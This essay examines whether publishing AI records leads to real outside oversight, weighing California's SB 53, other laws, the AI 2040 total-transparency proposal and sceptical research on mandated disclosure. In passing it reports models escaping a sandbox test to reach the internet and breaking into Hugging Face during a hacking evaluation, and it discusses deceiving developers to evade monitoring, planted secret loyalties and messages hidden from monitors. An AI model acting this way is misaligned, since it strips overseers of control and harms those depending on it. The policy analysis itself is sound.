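# Does Publishing AI Records Lead to Effective Outside Oversight?

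## What is disclosed about AI systems and how outsiders could act on it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and governments that use them publish a growing number of records about those systems. Some records cover where a system is used and for what purpose, while others give safety test results or describe what happened when something went wrong. Recent laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require some of this disclosure. One hope behind these laws is that outsiders will read the records and hold the companies to account.

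This is usually called third-party oversight, meaning scrutiny that comes from people who neither run an activity nor work for those who do, and that can lead to a correction or a sanction. The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose a developer releases a new model with a long report on its tests, and a university researcher notices that the company left out a test it had promised in its safety policy. The researcher can write to the company, publish a critique, talk to a journalist or alert the state's attorney general. If the company does not answer and the attorney general has more urgent business, the model stays in use unchanged. The omission may well go unnoticed, too, if nobody reads that far into the report.

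Some people who think about AI governance favour radical transparency, which means publishing nearly all records of an activity by default, with narrow exceptions. Sceptics expect most published records to go unread. Others would rather arrange vetted access, which lets a few selected outsiders see confidential records, talk to staff or examine models on agreed terms.

### Deployment records, incident reports and evaluations

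A deployment record identifies an AI system that an organisation uses or offers, and usually gives its purpose and any restrictions on its use. Some governments collect these records in an AI register, a public list of the AI systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and Amsterdam's had an entry for the software that checks the number plates of parked cars against parking rights. Residents who read the entry learn that the system exists, which they need to know at least before they can object to it.

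An incident report is a record of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Its author may send it to an authority, make it public, or both. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, published an account of a break-in by an automated attacker. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its own account days later and traced the attack to models it had been testing.

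Before releasing a model, developers run many evaluations, which are tests of what it can do or how it behaves. They publish results in separate posts or in a system card, a report that accompanies the model and also covers its known risks. In one test that became public, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to break out of an isolated computer system and send a message back. The model did so, then built a multistep route to the wider internet. Such a result is relevant to whether the company should release the model and with what safeguards.

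The categories overlap. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills, so the break-in belonged in both a test report and an incident report.

### Three audiences

Debates about transparency often don't specify who should see the records, though this affects what can be done with them. Members of the public, including journalists, academics, customers and rival companies, see only what is published and can respond mostly by persuading, complaining or switching to other companies. A government office can receive confidential records and may have legal powers, but it may also have few staff and little technical expertise. Selected outsiders, such as auditors or invited researchers, can see material that the public cannot, but the terms of their access determine what they may examine and whom they may tell.

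A rule can serve one of these audiences without helping the others. Under California's law, for example, different readers receive different records.

### What the laws require

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model materially contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

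| Record under SB 53 | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: how a large developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk | The public, on the developer's website | Review at least yearly; material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a new model (a system card counts) | The public, on the developer's website | Before or at release |
| Summary of risk assessments of the developer's internal use of its models | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
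| Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services; exempt from public records requests | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Anonymised and aggregated summary of incidents | Legislature and Governor | Yearly, from 1 January 2027 |

Every frontier developer must put basic facts in the transparency report, such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The state must leave the same kinds of sensitive information out of its yearly summary of incidents.

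SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and death or injury from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED found that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

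*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, explains the reasoning behind this division of readers. It describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies are mainly responsible for verifying their claims. Members of the public can read a company's promises and its account of its own tests, but cannot compare them with the incidents the company has reported.

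The public does have some leverage. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks or compliance, or breaks its own framework. The last ground matters most for the researcher in the example above, because it lets the state hold a developer to its published policy. However, only the Attorney General can bring the case, and for a company at the $500 million threshold the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), announces a confidential portal through which members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

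New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53, but the amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and keeps the reports confidential. Illinois will go further by requiring a yearly independent audit and publication of at least a summary, though this duty starts only in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In the European Union, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The office has had the power to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

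California's current rules give selected outsiders a small role. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far third parties took part in their assessments, but does not require them to involve any. Two newer Californian laws set up a voluntary class of state-approved verifiers and, from 2029, a compulsory register of AI auditors, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends compulsory independent testing and wider incident reporting, but the legislature has yet to act on these proposals.

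### From publication to consequence

A published record leads to effective oversight only if someone other than its publisher reads it and finds a fault, an authority or the organisation itself responds, and the organisation then changes its conduct.

A little arithmetic makes the point more exact. Let N be the number of published records, r the share that outsiders examine, f the share of examined records in which they find a fault, and c the share of those faults that somebody corrects. Publication then corrects

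N × r × f × c

cases. The factor c covers the last two steps together, the response and the change in conduct.

A hypothetical state publishes 10,000 records a year on its agencies' use of AI. Journalists and volunteers examine 2 per cent of them, or 200, and find faults in 10 per cent of those, or 20. The agencies correct 5 of the 20. If the 200 records were a random sample, the full set contains about 1,000 faulty records, and outside scrutiny has led to the correction of one in every 200.

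Doubling any one factor doubles the yield if the others stay the same, but often they don't. Suppose the state publishes 20,000 records the next year and readers still have time for only 200. The share read, r, falls to 1 per cent and the yield stays at 5. Readers would do better to choose their 200 records more carefully. With a risk indicator, a rule or model that marks a record as suspicious, they might find faults in 40 per cent of the records they open. That would be 80 faults and, at the same rate of correction, 20 corrections. But if the agencies have staff to correct only 10 cases a year, the share corrected, c, drops and the yield cannot exceed 10. How much extra data, better tools or more responsive authorities would increase the yield depends on which step is the bottleneck.

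The bottleneck probably differs between kinds of AI record. Few companies train frontier models, and a determined reader could get through most of their system cards, so r can be high. Scrutiny of those cards depends more on whether they contain enough for a reader to detect a fault and whether anyone has to respond. For a national register with thousands of entries, the limit is more likely to be how many get read. The formula counts every correction equally, which is wrong when one fault is a clerical slip and another is a missed sign that a model can help to build a weapon.

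Its largest omission is deterrence. Officials and companies may behave better because somebody might read the record, even if nobody does. Suppose that publication makes the agencies in the invented state a little more careful, and they produce 950 faulty records instead of 1,000. That prevents 50 faults, ten times as many as the readers corrected, but no tally of successes would include them. Deterrence also makes the readers look less productive, because it leaves them fewer faults to find. But it presumably depends on the same sequence of steps. An official who has learned over several years that nobody reads the records, or that nothing happens when somebody does, has little reason to stay careful.

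Counting the cases that outsiders caught therefore cannot settle whether publication works. One also has to compare conduct with publication and without it.

### Why government contracts are the main comparison

The AI laws are too new for that comparison. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and California has not yet produced its first annual summary of incidents. Disclosure has a much longer history in government purchasing, where many governments began to publish tenders and contracts by default and researchers studied what followed.

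This reform, called open contracting, means publishing government tenders and contracts in usable form so that citizens and businesses can check them and act on them. *State of the Evidence* (McDevitt, 2022), a review for the Open Government Partnership, describes it across five stages of a purchase: planning, the call for bids, the award, the contract and its implementation. The definition covers using the data as well as publishing it, so it already includes most of the steps set out above.

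McDevitt cites an estimate that governments spend $13 trillion a year on public contracts. By 2020 every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had an electronic procurement system, as did over two-thirds of the countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. But governments openly published data on under 3 per cent of procurement spending worldwide. The review found more than 60 pieces of research on the effects of open publication. Many of them measure the combined effect of publication, electronic bidding and other changes made at the same time, so a fall in prices is weak evidence that outsiders read what was published.

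Contracts should also be easier to scrutinise than AI records. A contract has a price, a winner and often a known number of bidders, and readers can compare it with thousands of similar purchases. The losing bidders know the trade and have money at stake. A system card is a company's own description of tests that readers usually cannot repeat, and there is no losing bidder to contest it. If contract records drew little useful scrutiny despite these advantages, that would be a bad sign for AI records. Success with contracts would be weaker evidence that publishing AI records works, although there are so few frontier AI developers that a handful of competent readers could cover most of them.

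## The case for publishing nearly everything

The fullest proposal for radical transparency in AI is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. US Vice President JD Vance read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In their launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

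For such a deal to hold, each government must be able to check what happens in the other's data centres. In the transparency plan, a supplement to the scenario, the group also recommends "total research transparency", under which the public could see almost all the code, experiments and training records of every frontier company. That is far more than the system cards and incident summaries that current laws require.

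### How it would work

The plan separates inference data centres, which run finished models for customers, from research data centres, which hold everything needed to produce a new model. Technology companies would still own and operate them, but on shared campuses where American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to help make sure each company logs its activity.

Everything in a research data centre goes into one of two internal databases. The opaque database holds model weights, activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs), and some of the training data and settings. No human, including the company's own staff, can look at it directly. The transparent database holds the rest, including code, prompts and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). People working inside the security boundary can read it, but outsiders have to request what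 they want.

The plan caps the information leaving through those requests at about 1 megabyte per second and auctions that capacity. Whatever a bidder extracts also goes into a third database, which anyone can read for free, along with a log of what the company's researchers do with the computers. An outsider can also ask an AI to search the internal database and write a short report, so only the report has to leave. The group expects almost all algorithms to become public immediately.

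The cap is meant to prevent theft of the weights. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes, and sending it out at 1 megabyte per second would take 23 days. But a thief would have to disguise the transfer within traffic that anyone can inspect. Using 1 per cent of the channel, the transfer would take about six years, and using 0.1 per cent, over sixty. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, puts the time needed at decades. For a model of this size, theft would take that long only if somebody checked the outgoing traffic well enough to confine a thief to well under 1 per cent of it.

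Members of the public could also buy computing time inside the research data centres, run experiments on half-trained models and watch the progress of a training run. The plan would keep ordinary use of AI much more private than development and evaluation. Companies could run models behind the frontier without recording customers' conversations, though they would have to log work in dangerous fields such as pandemic-related biology. Guards would carry those logs to the research sites for safety researchers to study.

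### Why publish instead of sending inspectors

The group's main argument is about who can advise governments. Officials would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which training methods to ban and whether to accept a company's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to build or use. The only experts who now have up-to-date evidence work for the companies that officials want to regulate. Governments could share the evidence with rival companies and chosen academics, but they might choose badly, and rivals share an interest in avoiding industry-wide rules. If the evidence is public, anyone who spots a weak assumption in a safety case can write it up. Courts and legislators can then use analyses by people whom neither the company nor the regulator selected.

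*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) supports this case from experience. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and had just run a project to inform the public about the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to justify each question by connecting it to that risk, so it could ask whether a model used a particular worrying design but could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of them.

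Once METR could talk to a wider range of peers, those peers raised many new considerations. This is one evaluator's account of one project, but it is a real case of extra readers noticing things a small group had missed.

Another argument concerns cheating. A company that wants to hide a forbidden training run from a few overworked auditors can learn what they usually check. It would find it much harder to predict what thousands of strangers will do with the same logs. Suppose that each independent analysis has a probability p of exposing the run. The chance that at least one of n analyses succeeds is

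1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 per cent, five auditors have about a 5 per cent chance of catching the company, while 200 outsiders have an 87 per cent chance. The result depends heavily on people working independently. If all 200 use the same software with the same instructions, they have done something close to one analysis, and the chance falls towards 1 per cent.

More readers also don't help if the evidence never reaches the logs. In the AI Futures Project's discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter noted that the transparency plan acknowledges in a footnote that a company could carry on secret research through messages hidden inside the monitored channels. The commenter wanted a measured limit on how much information could be hidden that way, comparable to the precise figures the group gives for verifying computing power.

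The group also thinks publication would nearly eliminate the threat of secret loyalties, where a company or government trains a model to serve its own interests while the model appears to serve the user. Governments and armies may come to depend on such models. The plan would put every training step on public record, so catching a hidden bias would not depend on government auditors, who might be too busy to notice it or might share it. But the record would be incomplete, because a significant part of the training data stays in the opaque database, where a developer could plant a loyalty. Outsiders could still test the model itself, but they would have to guess what to test for.

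Finally, publication would remove much of the reward for secret research. The group's example is "neuralese", model reasoning in internal numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers consider readable reasoning helpful for safety, but each company has a reason to work on neuralese because a competitor might develop it first. If every discovery became public immediately, the company that succeeded would lose the safety benefit and gain no lasting advantage. Inspection by auditors would not have this effect, since the company could still keep the method from its rivals. Partial disclosure would provide most of the plan's other benefits in weaker form, but this one depends on publishing nearly everything.

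Commenters on LessWrong doubted that the reward would vanish. One pointed out that a company still gains from being the first to use a method. Another expected companies to shift towards research that only they could exploit, for instance because it requires their own data or hardware, and to spend less on the rest. An author of the scenario replied that lower spending on algorithms was intended, since the group wants progress to come mainly from computing power, which governments can control more easily. This reply does not address the shift towards research that only one company can exploit. The scenario also calls for regulation to steer companies towards progress that does not spread easily, such as large collections of training tasks, which would let them keep some of the private advantage that publication was supposed to take away.

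### What it would cost

The transparency plan compares total transparency with two more restrictive regimes and roughly estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under each.

| Regime | What leaves the research data centres | Share of algorithms leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all research material, except weights, much of the training data and a little other sensitive information | About 67% |
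| Filtered transparency | Finished models, redacted reports by auditors, and researchers going home | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models only; researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot communicate with outsiders | About 14% |

A fourth option, banning large-scale AI research, would leave few new algorithms to leak. Filtered transparency is a form of vetted access, because the auditors inside see much more than the public does.

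The group calls these figures very rough, says its members are not security experts and invites better forecasts. The figures also lack a time scale, which matters because a method that leaks after three years does less damage than one that leaks after a week. If they are about right, moving from filtered to total transparency adds 20 percentage points of leakage, and nearly half of the algorithms would leak anyway through people who remember them. The group accepts the extra leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. It also expects secret projects to be short of chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project using the remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

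This reasoning fails if somebody finds a method that needs few chips. One LessWrong commenter considered that likely and wanted nearly the opposite policy: restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearance and criminalize spreading it, much as governments treat nuclear weapons design. An author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases, but was open to them if the political will appeared. Another commenter objected that a government can release a withheld method later but cannot take back a published one. The scenario's authors accept that a new paradigm would go straight to any secret projects. Publishing a contract or incident summary by mistake carries a much smaller risk, such as embarrassing a company or exposing a trade secret.

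*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025), which was published before the plan, argues that secret development makes both loss of control and concentration of power more likely. Discussion of the essay included a comparison with the Manhattan Project, which kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The comparison is only suggestive, but it illustrates how secrecy can shut out domestic overseers without stopping foreign spies.

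Publishing nearly everything could also distort the evaluations that developers publish today, because a company that cannot hide its results may avoid tests that could make it look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour by its models. The group calls this "safety theater" and admits that filtered transparency would discourage less of this research, since only auditors and other companies would see the results. If companies avoided such tests, outsiders would find fewer faults in the published record even though the models were no safer. The plan would offset some of this by letting outsiders run their own experiments, but a law that compelled companies to publish results without giving anyone else access to the models would lack that safeguard.

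The largest obstacle is political opposition, which the group expects from the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch. Cotra calls total transparency "a very tall order", because companies would have to give up enormously valuable intellectual property and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system built on outside auditing. No single state or country could adopt the full plan alone, so in practice its arguments are more useful as reasons to expand particular disclosures.

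### Whether enough capable people would read it

The many-readers argument holds only if there are enough readers. At full capacity, a channel of 1 megabyte per second carries about 86 gigabytes a day. If that were all English text, at roughly six bytes a word, it would be more than 14 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads 120,000 words, so each research campus with such a channel would need about 120,000 full-time readers to keep up. Much of the material would be code, numbers or duplicates, and nobody needs to read all of it. But presumably only a small fraction of people who can read could recognise a dangerous training method.

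The auction partly addresses this. Material leaves the internal database because somebody wanted it enough to bid, so the public database should contain fewer unopened files than a government website that receives everything automatically. But wealthy bidders would have the most influence over what gets published, and many of them would be rival AI companies.

Those rivals may also be the best readers. Cotra thinks researchers at competing companies have the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to object when a company breaks the rules. They could act somewhat like the losing bidder on a government contract. They have less incentive to expose a bad practice that the whole industry shares, since doing so would invite restrictions on their own company. Independent researchers would have to expose those practices instead. The group plausibly argues that many more people have the skills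 for safety research than have access to the latest models, but it doesn't estimate how many would spend their time reading other people's logs.

Supporters of the plan can reply that AI will do most of the reading. Software already screens government tenders for suspicious patterns, and current models can handle material that is far less structured. The plan's AI searches of the internal database depend on this ability. A model could examine more material than the outgoing channel could ever carry, then send out a page of conclusions.

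Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested how well models do its staff's work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average against the standards Epoch applies to human work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

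Much of the work of reading long records is picking out the key findings, so these results count against leaving the job to AI for now. They count less against splitting it between AI and humans, because Epoch set broad professional tasks, whereas an outsider might ask a model something much narrower, such as whether a company ran every test it had promised or whether a training run exceeded an agreed limit. A human can open a file the model points to and check it, but checking what the model overlooked is much harder. AI readers therefore look better suited to catching breaches of known rules than to noticing the unexpected dangers that, in Cotra's account, questionnaires tend to miss. This could change soon, since the best score rose by 17 points in about three weeks if the two rounds of Epoch's tests are comparable.

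Better scores would not remove shared blind spots. A few companies make the strongest models, so thousands of outsiders might in effect run only a handful of different analyses, and the favourable arithmetic, which assumes independent readers, would no longer apply. Some would also be using a company's model to inspect that company's research. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told senators that AI already writes almost all the code at the leading companies, and warned that people there will come to rely on AI-generated explanations of what is happening. Outsiders would face the same difficulty with less background knowledge. In the scenario, AIs from other companies and countries watch one another for suspicious behaviour, which should help as long as they make different mistakes.

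### What happens after somebody finds a fault

The scenario *AI 2040* depicts the process working well. In an episode set in 2031, a company makes a breakthrough in continual learning, which lets a model keep learning while in use. Safety cases at that point rely on studying a model before its release, so a model that can gain new abilities afterwards would invalidate them. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice the breakthrough quickly, and the debate over what to do takes place in public.

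A LessWrong commenter described a more pessimistic scenario. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a change to its training data, and academics write to the American AI safety agency to report that the company's model seems to have become smarter. The agency's 200 staff also have messages about bias in a European model, the persuasive powers of a Brazilian one and the effect of an ocean data centre on fish. By the time officials raise the matter with India, several other companies have probably copied the method. Evidence of danger emerges a month later and takes another month to reach a busy President. The commenter accepted that AI assistants would help the agency but did not expect them to fix its dysfunction.

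The story is invented, but the worry is reasonable. If 200 outsiders each analyse a training run in which the company did nothing wrong, and 5 per cent of them raise a false alarm, the agency receives about ten false alarms. More readers make it more likely that somebody finds a real violation, but they also give officials more false alarms to check.

Even a competent agency would need a way to decide what is allowed. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes public knowledge of how companies train their models but objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. When openness exposes a questionable practice in the scenario, the outcome depends on whether most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. A commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, made the related point that the people in charge can still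 explain away the evidence after it appears.

In response to the critique, one of the scenario's authors said that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better structure if somebody proposed one. The author thought open research would still improve on present arrangements even if governments had to improvise case by case. That may be true, but any improvement would then come from better-informed bargaining among governments, and outside readers would have no power to force a correction.

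## The case that published records mostly go unused or mislead

Outsiders who cannot force a correction can still embarrass a company or alert a regulator, but only if somebody reads and understands the records. Sceptics doubt that this happens often. Their best-known work concerns consumers and predates the current AI laws. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) studied laws that make lenders, doctors and sellers give people standard information so that they can choose better. They found several hundred such laws in three American states. After surveying research on whether disclosure helped, they concluded that it regularly fails because it requires lawmakers, disclosers and readers to do too many things they are unlikely to manage. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more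 harm than good".

### Readers without the time, skill or motive

Much of the evidence comes from studies of small print. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite Bakos and colleagues, who found that about one person in 1,000 looked at a website's standard terms before agreeing to them. The median visit lasted 29 seconds, too short to read even 150 of the 2,000 or more words. Extra effort by the discloser helps less than one might expect. Hall and colleagues used letters, phone calls, repetition and quizzes to teach patients how health insurers' payments to doctors create conflicts of interest, but most patients still could not answer more than half of the questions.

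Shorter forms would reduce the overload from any single disclosure, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider also describe an "accumulation" problem. Lawmakers consider each disclosure separately, while readers face all of them at once, along with everything else in life.

These findings apply only partly to oversight. The software company PC Pitstop once put a clause in its licence promising $1,000 to a user who responded, and it took four months and 3,000 downloads before anyone did. That is a dismal result for consumer protection, because everyone else learned nothing from the text, but one reader may be enough for oversight if that reader tells the others.

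However, PC Pitstop paid its reader, whereas finding most faults in public records earns the reader nothing. Suppose a week of reading costs an outsider $2,000 in lost earnings and has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a correction worth $10 million, spread evenly over a million people. The expected benefit to the public is $500,000, but the reader's own share is 50 cents. The work therefore falls to people with another reason to do it, such as journalists, campaigners and competitors.

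The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records. According to the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, journalists designed the law for journalists, but businesses now make the overwhelming majority of requests, often to gather commercial intelligence. Heavy use of public records therefore doesn't guarantee much scrutiny of government.

Fewer people probably have the skill to use AI records than loan records. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, observe that efforts to open up algorithms often lack a critical audience, since most citizens have neither the knowledge nor the resources to challenge an automated decision. An earlier paper, *Transparent to whom?*, concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without such an audience.

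### Seeing without understanding or control

Even capable readers may learn less from published records than they hoped. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute the assumption that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could not say exactly where the error arose, even with complete access to the system. Outsiders with a copy of the code would hardly have done better. Many systems also keep changing, so even the full code, training data and test data would describe them only at one moment.

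Understanding a system also does not give people control over it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of the data broker industry, which trades in personal information and has so far withstood calls for openness. They warn that if misconduct continues after it is exposed, the public may simply become more cynical. They recommend examining the people and institutions around the software as well as the software itself.

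The Dutch childcare benefits scandal supports that advice. An algorithm disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background, and officials reportedly justified decisions by saying the algorithm had produced them. Readers could not have learned from a published description of the algorithm alone how much officials deferred to it.

This argument is strongest against publishing code or model weights and weaker against publishing evaluations and incident reports, which describe behaviour. A reader can ask what a developer did after a model broke out of a test environment without knowing why it broke out. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, add that disclosure is meant only to make oversight possible. If no parliament, court or regulator uses the information, they blame those institutions, not transparency. That is a fair defence of disclosure in principle,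 but in practice a government that publishes records without strengthening those institutions should still not expect much to happen.

### The discloser chooses what is visible

Busuioc and colleagues distinguish between disclosure, in which outsiders get the original documents, and communication, in which an organisation explains in its own words something it keeps hidden. They criticised the draft EU AI Act for relying on explanations that no outsider would check. A system card, which a developer writes about its own tests, is mostly communication in this sense.

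Raw records leave less room for spin, but they are harder to read, and an organisation can exploit that too. Ananny and Crawford describe an organisation that responds to a demand for its records by printing everything, so that investigators must search hundreds of reams of paper for anything incriminating.

A formally correct disclosure can also protect whoever issues it. American courts may strike an oppressive term from a contract, but often only if the seller concealed it or surprised the buyer with it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that a seller with a signed copy of the required form can show that nothing was hidden, even if the buyer never read the form. Aula and Erkkilä warn that selective transparency can also give users a false sense of security.

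California's SB 53 partly reverses the legal effect by penalising large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. But that gives cautious developers a reason to make few promises, or vague ones.

### Disclosure in place of binding rules

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers like disclosure because it looks cheap and easy. It needs almost no public spending, leaves prices and products alone, and draws little opposition. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which requires lenders to state their credit terms, by 92 votes to none. Forty years later, after a wave of ruinous mortgage lending, reformers still saw disclosure as central to the solution, and a new law required lenders to disclose the full annual cost of a loan three days before the deal.

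Meanwhile, lawmakers may consider the problem solved and avoid the harder work of writing rules that constrain lenders directly. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) urges them to decide which problems need real regulation and then assess what would help.

This claim is difficult to test, because nobody can observe whether a legislature would otherwise have passed a stronger law. The short history of AI law gives it limited support. Illinois's audit requirement and the California governor's call for mandatory testing both came after SB 53. Disclosure may have made these steps easier or delayed them.

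### Three fallacies about AI training data

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply such doubts to laws on training data in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. Their main case is AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. They describe three fallacies, each a failure to notice a gap between what a law requires and what it is meant to achieve.

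The *specification gap* is the gap between a law's goal and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data include copyrighted material, but a novelist can't learn from a general "yes" whether a developer used a particular novel. The novelist would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit a document and learn whether it was in the training data. No current policy requires developers to provide this access.

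Lobbying helped create the gap. Critics of the bill complained about trade secrets and vague definitions, and legislators weakened the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". They also let developers give general ranges instead of the exact number of data points.

The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what rules require and what anyone checks. Advocates of AI transparency often cite food labels as a model, so Shen and colleagues examined how American authorities police them. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless abandoned random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors can sue, as POM Wonderful did when it accused Coca-Cola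 of misleading claims about pomegranate juice, but consumers have no federal right to do so.

AB 2013 names no enforcement agency. The state would probably have to use its general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas fines for breaking transparency duties under the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Honest disclosure may also invite copyright or privacy claims. Let q be the chance that the state penalises an omission, F the penalty, and L the expected legal cost of disclosing the fact. A developer that cares only about money will disclose if

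q × F > L

Even if the state catches every omission, the expected fine, q × F, is at most $2,500 for a single violation. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit makes the expected legal loss, L, $10,000, so a developer comparing only these amounts stays silent. Yet OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published something, and Anthropic tried to cover every required item, so reputation or caution evidently influences developers too. But Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three statements is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data, or to prompt a change in training practices.

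The *impact gap* is the gap between accurate information and better conduct. Readers may not understand what they receive. American home buyers, for example, face 50 different disclosure forms, which do not curb predatory lending. Readers may also have no alternative developer to turn to, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. And companies may respond badly. After a law required food makers to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company is less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. Google states under AB 2013 that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some include personal information. This resembles the sesame response because it protects the company and gives a reader little to act on.

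Shen and colleagues want to keep disclosure. They recommend a standard format, one responsible agency with enough resources, and records that journalists, academics and nonprofits can interpret for everyone else.

### Records that change the work

Publication requires a record worth publishing, and the duty to keep that record can change the work itself. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on an idea from the 1990s that an organisation must rearrange an activity into units a computer can record before the computer can track it. The paper uses "accountability capture" to mean doing this to satisfy an overseer, along with the side effects. For example, some employers measure office attendance by counting badge swipes, so some staff swipe in and leave soon afterwards. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

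Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87 said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 58 said record-keeping had changed the organisation. Fifty of those 58 called the changes positive, citing benefits such as better compliance and efficiency. Some said colleagues took more care over documentation. But 23 said employees had resisted or evaded the process. One described people altering records in bulk to meet their performance targets and changing them back after the audit.

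The survey supports the sceptics less than that anecdote suggests. The respondents came from an online panel, most had five years' experience or less, and they reported impressions rather than measured behaviour. Only 31 said their organisation kept records for legal or regulatory reasons, while 74 mentioned monitoring or improving the system's performance. The results therefore concern internal records much more than published ones. On balance, they also support the idea that people behave better when somebody might check.

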